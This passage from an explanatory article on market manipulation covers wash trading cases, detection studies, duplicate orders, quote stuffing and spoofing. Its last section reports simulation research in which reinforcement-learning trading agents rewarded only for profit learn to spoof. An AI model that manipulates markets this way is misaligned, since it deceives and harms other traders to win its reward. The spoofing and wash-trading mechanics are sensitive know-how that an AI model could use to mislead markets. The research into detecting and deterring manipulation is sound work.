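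He can produce volume alone, but narrowing the spread would be riskier because anyone can trade against a quote while it stands. Volume is still a popular stand-in for liquidity, partly because exchanges publish it as a single number. Websites rank tokens and exchanges by volume, and some exchanges want to see enough of it before they list a token. A token issuer who wants a listing therefore has a reason to buy volume even if no exchange pays for it.

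### When trading with yourself pays

For each dollar of volume, the wash trader's profit is

Profit = r − (m + t) − qL

Self-trading is profitable when r > m + t + qL, where r is the reward per dollar of volume, m and t are the maker and taker fees, q is the share of volume in which an outsider takes one side, and L is the average loss per dollar of that volume. If the exchange pays makers a rebate, it can be counted in r or as a negative m, but not both.

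If an exchange charges makers 0.02% and takers 0.05%, a trader who trades with himself pays both fees, or 0.07% of his volume. If outsiders intercept 2% of that volume and he loses 0.5% of the intercepted amount, his total cost rises to 0.08%. He then makes $200 on every $1 million he trades with himself if the reward is 0.1%, but loses $300 if it is 0.05%.

If an outsider fills one of the trader's orders, the trader is left with an unwanted position. The trader has to pay the spread to close it, and loses more if the outsider had better information about the price. This rarely happens in a market where almost nobody else trades, so volume is cheapest to manufacture in the illiquid tokens and contracts whose owners most want them to look actively traded.

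### Gu and Lee

On 18 February 2021, the head of a retail broker told a congressional committee that his firm had pioneered options trading without commissions or contract fees. Suyun Gu, a Miami-based seller of nutritional supplements, watched at least part of the hearing. According to the complaint filed by the SEC (2021), he understood that the broker's customers didn't pay the exchanges' taker fees. He already had an account with another broker, which passed the exchanges' maker rebates on to its customers. The next day he opened an account at the commission-free broker and told his friend Yong Lee about the idea.

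They traded put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. They chose options that hardly anybody else would want, such as the right to sell Rocket Companies at $5 a share when the stock was trading at $26.86. On 4 March, Gu used the account that earned rebates to place an order to sell 500 of these options, and eight seconds later he bought them with the account that paid no taker fee. He then reversed the trade, again placing the waiting order from the rebate account. Within 35 seconds of his first order, he had produced 1,000 contracts of volume and $430 in rebates, before commissions, and he held no more options than when he started.

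The exchange charged takers 50 cents a contract and paid makers up to 53 cents, adding the other 3 cents to attract liquidity. Gu's rebate broker kept 10 cents and passed on 43. His other broker sent its orders to wholesale market makers, which paid the taker fee when they routed an order to an exchange. So for every contract Gu traded with himself, a wholesaler paid 50 cents and the exchange paid 3, while Gu received 43 cents and the rebate broker received 10.

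Lee's totals fit the profit condition. He traded about 405,000 contracts with himself and received at least $174,000 in rebates, or 43 cents a contract. After commissions and fees he kept at least $51,334, about 13 cents a contract, which puts his costs at around 30 cents. Someone else paid the 50-cent taker fee that was supposed to make self-trading unprofitable. If his second broker had charged him that fee, he would have lost 37 cents on each contract.

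The exchange's own prices could also have made self-trading profitable. A firm that received the full 53 cents and paid the 50 cents itself would have gained 3 cents on every contract it traded with itself, before other costs.

Gu testified that exchanges pay these rebates to promote liquidity, and admitted that he hadn't been trying to provide any. The SEC (2021) alleged that the scheme distorted volume in some contracts and drew other traders into otherwise illiquid options. Those traders would have found few genuine counterparties when they wanted to sell.

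Both brokers froze the accounts on 4 March, two weeks after Gu had started. Lee stopped, but Gu carried on until mid-April through other brokers, using relatives' and friends' accounts. In total, he traded about 2.9 million contracts and made a net gain of at least $668,671. In September 2024 a federal court in New Jersey ruled against him without a trial. The SEC (2025) reported that the court found he had gone to great lengths to hide the scheme, and that it later ordered him to give up $621,703, with $134,663 in interest, and pay a penalty of the same amount as the $621,703. Lee had settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, agreeing to give up his $51,334 gain and pay a little interest and a $25,000 penalty.

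### Coinbase's two programs

A company can trade with itself even when it isn't trying to collect a reward. Between January 2015 and September 2018, the crypto company Coinbase ran two trading programs on its own exchange, GDAX. One program, Hedger, bought and sold coins so that Coinbase's brokerage business had enough for its customers. The other, Replicator, was meant to keep GDAX liquid by copying other people's orders from busy order books into quieter ones. Sometimes the two programs' orders matched, and Coinbase bought from itself.

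The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, settled with Coinbase in March 2021. The CFTC found that Coinbase had recklessly reported false, misleading or inaccurate information about volume and liquidity, because its published totals included trades between the two programs. *In the Matter of Coinbase Inc* describes the programs as having independent purposes, and contains no finding that anybody meant them to trade with each other. The rules of GDAX, Coinbase's exchange, disclosed that the company traded there, but not that it used more than one program and more than one account. Coinbase paid $6.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

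Coinbase published the volume on its website, and CoinMarketCap, which lists prices and volumes for crypto tokens, collected it from there. Coinbase's transaction data also went to the firm that publishes the CME Bitcoin Real Time Index, and directly to the NYSE Bitcoin Index. People who had never used GDAX could therefore have relied on these trades.

The order gives no total for the trades between Hedger and Replicator, so it's impossible to tell how much they distorted the figures. Anyone who runs several automated traders could have the same problem, because each program can follow its instructions correctly and still produce volume by trading with the others. If Coinbase had judged Replicator by the volume in the quieter books, it would have credited the program with sales to Hedger.

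The order also covers an employee who did this on purpose. For six weeks in August and September 2016, soon after GDAX began to offer trading between Litecoin and Bitcoin, he traded the pair with himself to make it look successful. His trades made up between 0.62% and 99% of daily volume. The CFTC held Coinbase, as his employer, liable for his conduct.

### Volume for sale

Token issuers can hire a firm to manufacture volume for them. In October 2024, federal prosecutors in Boston unsealed charges against four crypto firms that called themselves market makers: Gotbit, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade. The FBI caught three of them by setting up NexFundAI, a fake crypto company with its own website and token. The three firms offered to trade the token with themselves.

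*Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, quotes the firms' sales pitches. An employee of CLS Global said that its algorithm "basically does self-trades, buying and selling", to make the token look alive and attract interest. Two employees of ZM Quant allegedly described trading ten or twenty times a minute to raise the volume and the price. MyTrade's "Volume Support" service gave clients a dashboard on which they could set the amount of daily wash trading they wanted on each exchange.

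The firms tracked how much of the volume was real. Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, allegedly had spreadsheets that compared "Created Volume" with "Market Volume". The dashboard in CLS Global's proposal separated the firm's own volume from external volume. The firm and its client could therefore see how much trading came from outsiders, while anyone looking at the exchange saw only the total.

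Clients wanted trading volume for several reasons. CLS Global's employee said it would help NexFundAI meet exchanges' listing requirements. MyTrade's founder, Liu Zhou, said enough volume could persuade exchanges to waive their listing fees. Some issuers also wanted to sell their own tokens at a higher price to the buyers the activity attracted. Zhou said, "we have to make [the other buyers] lose money in order to make profit".

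In the profit condition, r here is the client's fee divided by the volume the firm has promised. The client may be willing to pay well above the exchange fees. For a client who expects to sell $1 million of tokens to newcomers, a few thousand dollars a month for volume is a small expense. Exchanges can make this more expensive by raising their trading fees, but they would have to raise them a lot to deter it.

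CLS Global traded NexFundAI on Uniswap, which has no order book. Traders there buy from and sell to a shared pool of tokens, and pay a fee to whoever supplied the pool. Someone who buys with one wallet and sells the same amount with another isn't trading directly with himself, but he still adds volume while leaving his combined holdings almost unchanged. If the issuer supplied most of the pool, as issuers of new tokens often do, most of the fee goes back to the issuer.

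Most of these firms have since admitted what they did. CLS Global pleaded guilty in January 2025. That April, a court ordered it to pay $428,059 and barred it from US crypto markets for three years, according to *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts). The SEC (2025) obtained a civil judgment for nearly the same amount, from which CLS Global may deduct what it paid in the criminal case.

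Gotbit's penalty was much larger. *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm "Gotbit" and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, reports that in June 2025 the firm forfeited about $23 million in crypto and received five years' probation, during which it must cease to operate. Andriunin, who had pleaded guilty, received eight months in prison. Gotbit had taken tens of millions of dollars from clients since 2018. Zhou had pleaded guilty in October 2024, leaving ZM Quant as the only one of the four firms with unresolved charges in June 2025.

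Prosecutors in California brought a second set of cases in March 2026. They charged ten people from four firms, Gotbit, Vortex, Antier and Contrarian, and had three of the defendants extradited from Singapore, according to the IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026). Two of the ten had already pleaded guilty and been sentenced, according to DanvilleSanRamon's *10 crypto firm executives employees charged over alleged token price manipulation scheme* (2026).

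The sentences for individuals have been short. In May, a judge sentenced one of the Californian defendants, a 26-year-old whose role the judge considered relatively minor, to time served and ordered him to return to India (Eslinger, 2026, *Crypto 'Wash Trading' Co. Employee Ordered To Self-Deport*). In August, a court in Massachusetts gave the founder of a market-making platform no prison time (Muyskens, 2026, *Crypto Platform Founder Sentenced In Wash-Trading Case*).

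### Exchanges that pay for volume

Some exchanges have openly paid for volume, usually in their own tokens. FCoin, a crypto exchange that opened in 2018, refunded its customers' trading fees in its own token. A customer who traded with himself paid a fee in a currency such as bitcoin and received tokens worth the same amount, so r equaled m + t. The refund alone would have left him even, but FCoin also shared most of its fee income with token holders. He could make money from that income or from a rise in the token's price, and he could lose money if the price fell before he sold. Within weeks, FCoin reported more volume than much older exchanges.

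LooksRare, which opened in January 2022, was a marketplace for NFTs, unique tokens that often represent digital pictures. It charged 2% on each sale and handed out a fixed number of its own tokens every day, divided among buyers and sellers according to their volume. With a fixed pool, the reward per dollar falls as volume rises. If the day's pool is worth R and the cost of self-trading is c per dollar, wash traders can profitably add volume until

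Total volume = R ÷ c

With a pool worth $10 million and a cost of 2%, wash traders stop when total daily volume reaches $500 million. If honest customers trade $20 million of that, the other $480 million, or 96%, is wash trades. Honest customers pay $400,000 in fees on their $20 million. By the same formula, a pool worth less than that wouldn't attract wash traders, because even the first wash trade would lose money.

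The real LooksRare behaved much like this. Within weeks of LooksRare's opening, the data company CryptoSlam had classified more than $8 billion of the marketplace's sales as wash trades. Many of these trades involved NFTs whose creators took no royalty. A royalty raises c for anyone who sells an NFT to himself, so wash traders chose NFTs without one. The trades did very little for people who wanted to buy a picture.

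The prospect of a reward can be enough to motivate self-trading. Polymarket, a prediction market, charged no trading fees for years, and many users expected it to issue a token and give some to its most active customers. With m and t at zero, even a small chance of a future reward made self-trading worthwhile, provided that outsiders didn't intercept the orders.

### How much volume is false?

Regulators can ask a broker who owns an account, but researchers usually have only the trade data. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2022) checked trades on 29 crypto exchanges in 2019 for unusual statistical patterns. Genuine trade sizes cluster at round numbers, such as 1 or 0.5 bitcoin, because people prefer them, whereas a program that generates volume has no reason to favor them. The study also checked how often each first digit occurs and how common very large trades are. The usual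 patterns appeared on regulated exchanges but not on many unregulated ones.

To estimate wash trading, the researchers calculated how many unrounded trades normally accompany a given number of round ones on regulated exchanges. They attributed any excess of unrounded trades on unregulated exchanges to wash trading. This excess averaged more than 70% of reported volume there.

This method can overestimate or underestimate false volume. If an unregulated exchange has more customers who trade through programs, their unrounded orders will look false, though the researchers think such differences are unlikely to explain their findings. Wash traders can also hide their trades by using round sizes. The estimate depends on the regulated exchanges being free of false volume. Coinbase was one of them, and Hedger and Replicator had traded with each other there until September 2018, the year before the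 study's data begin. If anything similar was still happening, the study would have underestimated false volume elsewhere.

Researchers can follow individual wallets on a blockchain. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) searched two early exchanges for groups of accounts that traded among themselves and ended with the positions they started with. It found $159 million of such trades and described this as a lower bound. Groups that end with different positions, or occasionally trade with outsiders, are harder to catch this way.

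In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025), Sirolly, Ma and colleagues at Columbia University tried to detect these looser rings on Polymarket. Their algorithm first gives high scores to wallets that tend to close their positions before the event is decided. It then repeatedly adjusts each wallet's score according to the wallets it trades with, until the scores settle. A genuine market maker also closes positions quickly, but its score falls because many of its customers hold theirs. A wallet that trades mainly with other quick closers keeps a high score.

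By this measure, about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years was probably wash trading. The share was close to 60% in December 2024, under 5% in May 2025 and about 20% in October 2025. The researchers couldn't see who owned the wallets, so they had no complete list of real wash trades to check their estimates against. A constant error wouldn't explain such large swings, but a change in how honest customers trade could account for some of them.

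These figures can't be averaged into a single rate for crypto, partly because they cover different places and years. The result also depends on whether the average counts each exchange equally or weights it by volume. If nine exchanges each report $10 million a day, 80% of it false, and a tenth reports $910 million, all of it real, the average exchange has 72% false volume, but only 7.2% of all volume is false. The asset manager Bitwise told the SEC in 2019 that about 95% of reported bitcoin volume was fake, a figure that included many exchanges few people used. Bitwise had an interest in a high number because it was applying to launch a bitcoin fund and wanted to show that the real market was small and orderly. Timing can matter just as much. Someone who sampled the Coinbase employee's Litecoin trades could have found less than 1% false volume on one day and nearly 100% on another.

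### Matched trades with an innocent explanation

Traders accused of wash trading often reply that the trades were accidental or had some other purpose, and sometimes this is true. A large firm may run dozens of independent trading programs, and two of them will occasionally trade with each other. A fund manager may sell shares from one client's fund to another's, in which case the manager arranges both sides but the shares do change owners. Even Hedger's trades with Replicator reflected some real demand, since Hedger was buying and selling to meet the needs of brokerage customers.

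Fast trading between unrelated firms can also look suspicious. An algorithm that searches for heavy trading with little change in position might flag the high-frequency traders who passed futures contracts among themselves during the 2010 flash crash, although they were separate firms risking their own money.

Whether such a trade breaks the law depends partly on the trader's intent, but for measuring liquidity it matters only whether someone outside the firm could have traded at that price. Hedger's purchases from Replicator are weak evidence of how many coins a stranger could have sold, even if nobody at Coinbase meant any harm. An exchange can keep accidental matches out of its figures by cancelling one of the two orders before they meet, if it knows that both accounts have the same owner. Gu's accounts were at different brokers and some were in other people's names, so this check would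 probably have missed his trades.

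## How can displayed orders mislead traders about the liquidity available?

A trader can withdraw a posted order at any moment until somebody trades with it, so a buyer who sees 2,000 shares on offer knows only that they were there when the exchange sent out the data. Traders cancel most of their orders, usually for ordinary and lawful reasons. But some post orders only so that others will see them, with no wish to trade at those prices.

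### The same order on several exchanges

Shares in a large company often trade on several exchanges. Suppose a market maker wants to sell 500 shares at $10.02 and doesn't know which exchange the next buyer will use. He can offer 500 shares on each of three exchanges and cancel the other two orders as soon as one fills. Anyone who adds up the three order books will count 1,500 shares from the market maker, although he only wants to sell 500.

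The extra orders are real. A buyer who reaches all three exchanges at the same instant can get all 1,500 shares, and the maker will have sold three times what he wanted. The maker takes this risk because he is faster than most buyers. When a slower buyer takes 500 shares on one exchange and then tries the next, the maker's order there will be gone.

Degryse, De Winne and colleagues (2025), in *Duplicated Orders, Swift Cancellations, and Fast Market Making in Fragmented Markets*, measured how much displayed liquidity disappears in this way. They used records from May 2013 for 91 European stocks, covering each stock's home exchange and three rival exchanges. Each order carried an anonymous code for the firm that sent it, so the researchers could follow a firm from one exchange to another. Whenever a firm's order filled on one exchange, they looked at the firm's orders on the same side of the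 book elsewhere and calculated

Duplicates cancelled = quantity before − quantity after − quantity traded

over a window of 10 milliseconds. For every 100 shares that filled, the average firm cancelled 19 on any one other exchange, and 59 when the researchers combined all the exchanges. Compared with everything on display, the amounts were small, at about 4% of depth. An earlier version of the study, by Degryse, De Winne and colleagues (2020), called this ghost liquidity.

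Firms probably did not cancel these orders to reprice them after the trade revealed news. If they had, they should have posted new orders soon afterwards, but in the next 10 milliseconds they cancelled still more on that side, on average. This does not rule out repricing by firms that waited longer before posting again. The 4% may be too low, because it leaves out duplicates that a fast buyer reached before the firm could cancel them. Counting every such trade as a duplicate raises the figure to almost 9%.

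*Multi-venue trading increases liquidity in EU equity markets despite duplicate orders* (2016), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, gives a much higher figure from the same month. In a sample of 100 stocks on 12 trading venues, 20% of orders were duplicates. The share was 34% for high-frequency traders and 12% for everyone else. But ESMA counted duplicates whether or not traders later cancelled them. Traders immediately cancelled only 24% of the unmatched duplicates, so most would still have been available to a second buyer.

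Degryse and colleagues found that when high-frequency traders duplicated more orders, their trading costs fell on all exchanges, and other algorithmic traders paid less on the rival exchanges. Slow traders paid slightly more on the home exchanges. ESMA concluded that trading on several venues had increased liquidity overall, but proposed adjusting for duplicate orders when measuring it. An exchange that rewards depth in its own book makes no such adjustment, so it may pay for the same 500 shares as two competitors.

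### Orders that last a fraction of a second

Hasbrouck and Saar (2009), in *Technology and liquidity provision*, studied 100 Nasdaq stocks on the electronic order book INET. Traders posted limit orders to the book and cancelled more than a third of them within two seconds. The researchers found evidence for two ordinary explanations of these "fleeting orders": some traders were replacing their orders to keep up with a moving price, and others were testing whether a hidden order would trade with them.

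Traders now cancel most orders. *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior* reports a cancellation rate of 5% in 1990, 9% in the mid-1990s and more than 94% in 2018, when about half of quotes lasted less than half a second. These figures come from different samples, but the SEC's *The Speed of the Equity Markets* (2013) also reports that at most a few percent of orders and quotes led to trades.

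Short-lived orders mislead a buyer about liquidity only if no similar offer is there when his order arrives. Nobody can read an offer on a screen and accept it within half a second, but if a maker replaces his offer of 500 shares at $10.02 with an identical one every half second, a buyer will nearly always find 500 shares there. Many orders also trade soon after they are posted: in SEC figures on the lifetimes of orders, about 19% of trades came within a tenth of a second of posting, as did about 35% of cancellations.

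### Quote stuffing

In quote stuffing, a trader sends and cancels huge numbers of orders to slow down competitors, who have to process them. Suppose a competitor's computer can process 50,000 messages a second, and the trader's burst brings the total to 80,000 in one second. At the end of that second, the computer still has 30,000 messages to process, so its picture of the order book is 0.6 seconds out of date. The trader can ignore his own messages and trade on the current prices.

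Jared Egginton, Bonnie Van Ness and Robert Van Ness found that trading in US stocks was more expensive and prices were more volatile during bursts of intense quoting. But a burst alone doesn't show why traders sent the quotes, and news can cause both heavy quoting and volatile prices. Jesse Blocher and others, cited by Degryse and colleagues, studied 2012 cancellations in S&P 500 stocks. They found that clusters of very heavy cancellation came mostly from high-frequency traders competing for first place in the queue rather than trying to trap investors.

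### How spoofing works

A spoofer wants other traders to believe his orders. Many trading programs use the quantities in the order book to forecast the price, often through a measure such as

Imbalance = (bids − asks) ÷ (bids + asks)

This is sensible in an honest market, because the price is more likely to rise when traders are waiting to buy far more shares than others are waiting to sell.

The imaginary stock has 2,000 shares on each side of the book, so its imbalance is zero. A trader who wants to sell 500 shares could sell them immediately at the best bid of $9.98. Instead he offers them at $10.02 and also bids for 6,000 shares at $9.97, just below the best bid. The book now holds 8,000 shares of bids and 2,500 of asks, so the imbalance is 0.52. Programs that now expect the price to rise buy shares at $10.02, including his 500, and he cancels the large bid. He earns $20 more than he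 would have by selling at $9.98, and the buyers have bought shares because of demand that didn't exist.

While the false bid is displayed, it also raises the measured average depth within 5 cents of the midpoint from 2,000 shares to 5,250.

The spoofer takes some risk with the false bid. If sellers fill the 500 shares of bids at $9.98, the next seller can trade with him, and he may end up with thousands of shares he doesn't want. He therefore has to keep his order behind other traders' orders and cancel it quickly when theirs trade. Spreading the false orders over several prices is called layering.

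A market maker who is willing to trade when he posts an order, but then changes his mind and cancels it, may leave the same record for that one order as a trader who never meant to trade.

### The Sarao case

The best-known spoofer is Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded S&P 500 futures. According to the CFTC's complaint, he had a commercial trading program altered to post four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices and move them with the market, so that they stayed at least three or four price steps above the best ask. Other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to trade against them, and Sarao cancelled the vast majority unfilled.

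On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, Navinder Sarao's spoof orders, which he intended to cancel before they were filled, were worth about $200 million. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, report the allegation that he replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. US prosecutors charged him with 22 criminal counts in April 2015. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

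It is much less clear how far Sarao contributed to the crash. The CFTC concluded that his orders were responsible for significant imbalances in the order book. But the 2010 report by CFTC and SEC staff had emphasised the mutual fund's $4.1 billion sale. ESMA's *Report on Trends, Risks and Vulnerabilities* (2016), published after he was charged, still described the crash as starting with that sale and didn't mention him. Wang and Wellman also point to a 2016 analysis by Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin that cast doubt on his role in causing the crash.

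The fund sold about twenty times as much as Sarao had on display. The CFTC also alleged that he used his layering program on more than 400 trading days, and almost all of them passed without a crash, so his orders weren't enough to cause one. They might still have made one more likely, because his program had been running for over two hours before the steepest fall. Waiting bids shrank during that time, and some makers may have withdrawn theirs because of the false selling pressure. We can't tell how much difference he made, because the order book doesn't record how those makers would have behaved without his orders.

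### Spoofing in simulated markets

In a simulation, researchers can run the same market with and without a spoofer. Wang and Wellman simulated a market for one security with either 28 or 65 ordinary traders, who arrived at random times and traded one unit at a time. Some ignored the order book and set prices from their own estimate of the security's value plus a random margin. Others learned from the book. For each possible price, these learners estimated how likely an order was to trade, and then chose the price with the best expected gain. For a bid at price P, the estimate was

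Chance of trading = successes ÷ (successes + failures)

The learner estimates the chance that a bid at price P will trade by dividing successes by the total of successes and failures. Successes are recent bids at P or lower that traded, plus asks at P or lower. Failures are bids at P or higher that went unfilled. With 6 successes and 4 failures, the estimate is 60%. If a spoofer then bids for 200 units at slightly above P and the order stays unfilled, the estimate falls to 3% once the order counts fully as 200 more failures. The learner then bids higher because a bid at P seems very unlikely to trade.

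In Wang and Wellman's simulations, a spoofer kept a 200-unit bid just below the best bid. Without the spoofer, average depth on each side was 12 units in the market with 28 traders and 30 in the market with 65. Wang and Wellman first let the ordinary traders settle on strategies that none had a reason to change, then ran 20,000 pairs of simulations in each setting, identical except for the spoofer. The spoofer raised prices in every setting where some traders learned from the order book, and raised them more in the smaller market. Those traders lost more than the traders who ignored the book gained by selling to them at higher prices.

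Spoofing increased the spoofer's own profit modestly. In a separate experiment, a trader bought at a low price, either spoofed or waited, and then sold. In the smaller market, the trader earned an average of 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without it, a gain of about 2%. In the larger market, the averages were 50.5 and 46.3, a gain of about 9%.

Wang and Wellman then let the ordinary traders choose their strategies again, with the spoofer present. Fewer of them learned from the order book, but in most settings some still did because its information remained useful, so the spoofer could still mislead them. The traders' total gains were generally lower than without spoofing, although the result was ambiguous in the larger market when traders had very poor information about the security's value.

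This spoofer had an unrealistic advantage, since he could react instantly and his false orders never traded. Gu, Wang and colleagues removed that advantage in a later simulation, described in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*. Their market had 12 learners, 12 traders who ignored the book, one spoofer and one market maker. They created nine levels of liquidity by varying the gap between the market maker's best bid and ask (16, 64 or 256 price steps, called ticks) and the spacing of the orders behind them. They averaged the results over 40,000 runs.

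The spoofer again placed a false bid for 200 units, along with a real order to sell one unit. One version always priced the sell order 1 tick above the security's estimated value. A second used whichever fixed markup had earned the most in tests, and a third used reinforcement learning to set the markup. The researchers had programmed the false bid into all three, so this experiment can't show whether an agent would start spoofing without being programmed to.

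The best fixed markup was 10 ticks in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid. In liquid markets, the spoofer made many sales at a small profit and did little damage to the learners. In illiquid markets, it sold less often but at a much higher price, and the learners lost substantially more. A 1-tick markup benefited the learners in some markets because the spoofer's real sell orders were priced so low.

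Liquidity protected the learners in two ways. They could see from the market maker's asks near the true value that low bids could still succeed, and those asks also undercut the spoofer's sell order. In the most liquid market, a spoofer who updated his orders every 50 time steps on average earned 34.5% more than one who updated them every 167 steps, compared with 12.6% more in the least liquid market.

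These results suggest that spoofing does most harm in the thin markets where issuers and exchanges are most eager to buy liquidity. Evidence from real trading cited by Wang and Wellman is consistent with this. Eun Jung Lee and colleagues found that spoofers on the Korea Exchange usually chose volatile stocks of smaller companies. But Sarao traded in one of the most liquid futures markets in the world. He may have made a small profit many times, which is the pattern Gu and colleagues found there.

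The protection may also be weaker in reality than in the simulation. The simulated maker set its prices from the security's underlying value, so nobody could mislead it, and it never stopped quoting. A real maker might use the order book to set prices, or stop quoting after losing money to a spoofer. In either case, spoofing could reduce the genuine liquidity that was supposed to limit it.

### Telling a spoofer from a market maker

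Spoofers cancel nearly all of their large orders, but market makers also cancel nearly all of their orders. Citadel Securities' *Why Restricting Cancel Rates Can Increase Bid Ask Spreads* (2021) gives the example of a firm with one bid and one ask in the book. When somebody takes the ask, the firm may want to raise both prices. It must then cancel and replace its bid, so one of its two orders has traded and the other is cancelled, which makes its cancellation rate 50%.

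The arithmetic is sound, although Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an interest in being free to cancel, and more realistic numbers strengthen the argument. A maker who posts five bids and five asks on each of three exchanges has 30 orders in the book. If one trades and he cancels and replaces the other 29, his cancellation rate is nearly 97%. The rate is higher if he also has to change his prices when nobody trades.

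A high cancellation rate is poor evidence of spoofing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 trading firms are spoofers, and all 10 cancel more than 95% of their orders, but so do 300 honest firms. An investigator who suspects every firm above 95% will have 310 suspects, of whom only about 3% are spoofers. Some regulators limit how many orders a firm may send for each trade, but this mainly controls the load on an exchange's computers and doesn't identify spoofers.

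The pattern of orders around a trade is more informative. The table compares what three traders typically do when each has just sold shares.

| | Maker with duplicate orders | Maker changing his prices | Spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order sizes before the sale | Similar asks on several exchanges | Similar bids and asks | Large bids, small ask |
| What he cancels after the sale | The remaining copies of the ask | His old bid and any old asks | The large bids |
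| What he posts next | Nothing more on that side for the moment | A new bid and ask | No comparable bid |
| Which orders trade over time | Any of the copies | Both bids and asks | The small orders, hardly ever the large ones |

The timing of a cancellation isn't enough by itself to identify spoofing. The honest market maker in Citadel Securities' example cancels his bid just after selling, as a spoofer would. But he then posts a higher bid because he wants to buy the shares back, while a spoofer has no further use for a large bid once he has sold.

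Unequal order sizes can also have a legitimate reason. A market maker who owns too many shares may offer 5,000 and bid for only 100, then cancel the bid without replacing it if bad news arrives. Fill rates help distinguish him from a spoofer, because he most wants his large orders to fill. If a trader's small orders fill regularly while his large orders on the opposite side almost never do, and this happens hundreds of times, the pattern is very hard to explain as repeated changes of mind.

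An investigator also needs to see all of a trader's orders, because an exchange may see only the false orders if the real one is placed elsewhere. Gu and colleagues cite work by Alexis Stenfors and others on spoofing across pairs of related currency markets, which is hard to detect for this reason.

In April 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued an interim order against the broker Patel Wealth Advisors. The case depended on a pattern in the firm's trading. SEBI alleged that the firm had repeatedly placed large orders that it didn't intend to execute, traded on the opposite side, and then cancelled the orders. It barred the firm and four of its directors from the securities market and impounded about 32 million rupees (a little under $400,000) of alleged gains.

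Besides the trading records, investigators can sometimes examine how someone designed the program, as they did in the prosecution of the American trader Michael Coscia. Sarao's requests for changes to his software were useful evidence because they showed what he wanted it to do. If a program had learned by trial and error to place and cancel orders, there might be no such requests.

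## Do trading agents learn to manipulate markets without being told to?

In simulated markets, some trading agents do learn to manipulate without being told to. For example, an agent given the goal of making money can learn to spoof. But the experiments differ greatly in how much of the manipulation the researchers built in. Some researchers gave the agent a manipulative action and tested only whether using it was profitable, while others gave it ordinary orders and left it to combine them.

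### What the agent observes, does and earns

The designer of a reinforcement learning trading agent decides what it observes, which actions it can take, and what number it receives as a reward. A simple agent might observe whether it holds shares and whether it has orders waiting. It might be able to buy, sell, post a bid, cancel an order or do nothing. Its reward is usually its profit.

The agent starts by acting more or less at random. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, and adjusts the estimate toward

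Value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best action in the next situation

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent holds 500 shares of the imaginary stock, which it bought at $10.00. If it sells at the best bid of $9.98, its reward is −$10. If it first posts a large bid, as the spoofer in the previous section did, other programs may buy its shares at $10.02, for a reward of $10. The large bid earns nothing by itself and costs, say, 10 cents in fees. With γ at 0.9, the agent learns to value the bid at −0.10 + 0.9 × 10, or $8.90, so it will post the bid whenever it is in this situation.

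The agent doesn't need any idea of what the other programs believe, because its reward for a sale at $10.02 is $10 whether the buyers came because of real demand or because of a bid it was about to cancel. Rewarding only profit leaves the agent free to use any means its actions allow.

Programmers can't easily penalise spoofing in an agent's reward, because it is much harder to recognise during training than a failure such as a helicopter crash. Byrd (2022) points out in *Learning Not to Spoof* that some violations consist of actions that are acceptable individually, and that many financial rules refer to intent and lead to penalties only years later.

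### Manipulation as a ready-made action

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) is an early statement of the problem. It models a trader who wants her account to grow in a rising market by buying two kinds of futures contract. A small grid represents the levels of growth she can reach, and one square is blocked because the contract she wants is too illiquid. She can wait, or she can buy or sell either contract, honestly or by spoofing. Spoofing can move the blockage to another square.

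Most steps give a reward of −1, and reaching the target gives a reward of 1. From one square, a spoofer reaches the target in two steps, while an honest trader needs four to get around the blockage. Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares, often tied with an honest one.

The researchers then tried two deterrents. When they raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. When they instead made spoofing unreliable, so that it moved the blockage only half or a tenth of the time, spoofing was still optimal in several squares, though most of the best moves were in the directions an honest trader would have taken.

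The paper doesn't explain its spoofing cost of 4.53, but it appears to be close to the smallest cost that works. If the target gives a reward of 1 at every later step, a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 makes it worth 20 in total. If spoofing cost the same as an ordinary step, the two-step route would be worth 16.10 and the four-step route 12.58. To make the agent take the longer route from that square, spoofing therefore has to cost at least 3.52 more than an ordinary step, or 4.52 in total.

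A similar model of pinging, in which fast traders post and cancel orders to look for hidden ones, gave a similar result. Higher costs stopped the pinging, but uncertainty didn't.

This trader had very little to discover, because the researchers supplied the manipulative actions and their effects, then calculated the best strategy from complete knowledge of the rules, without trial and error. They also chose the grid with the question in mind, and wrote that manipulation might not be optimal on other grids. Their model is therefore about which penalties would deter someone who already knows how to spoof.

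### Spoofing assembled from ordinary orders

Byrd left more to the learning agent, which traded in a simulated stock market with 1,000 traders who traded on their own valuations of the stock and ten fast traders who forecast the price from imbalances in the order book. The agent could buy immediately, post a bid slightly below the current price, sell everything it held, cancel its orders, refresh its bid, or do nothing. It observed a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether the market had moved since it posted a bid. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

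Byrd compared this agent with two hand-written trading rules, one honest and one that spoofed, and with a restricted learner that could only buy, sell or do nothing. The learners trained for ten simulated days, then he measured their results over ten more. He repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives average results per day. It leaves out the order-book trader with the fastest connection, which did better than the other nine. The last column gives the average score from a program Byrd had trained to recognise spoofing, where 1 means certain spoofing.

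| Trader | Its profit | Result of each of the nine order-book traders | Recogniser's score |
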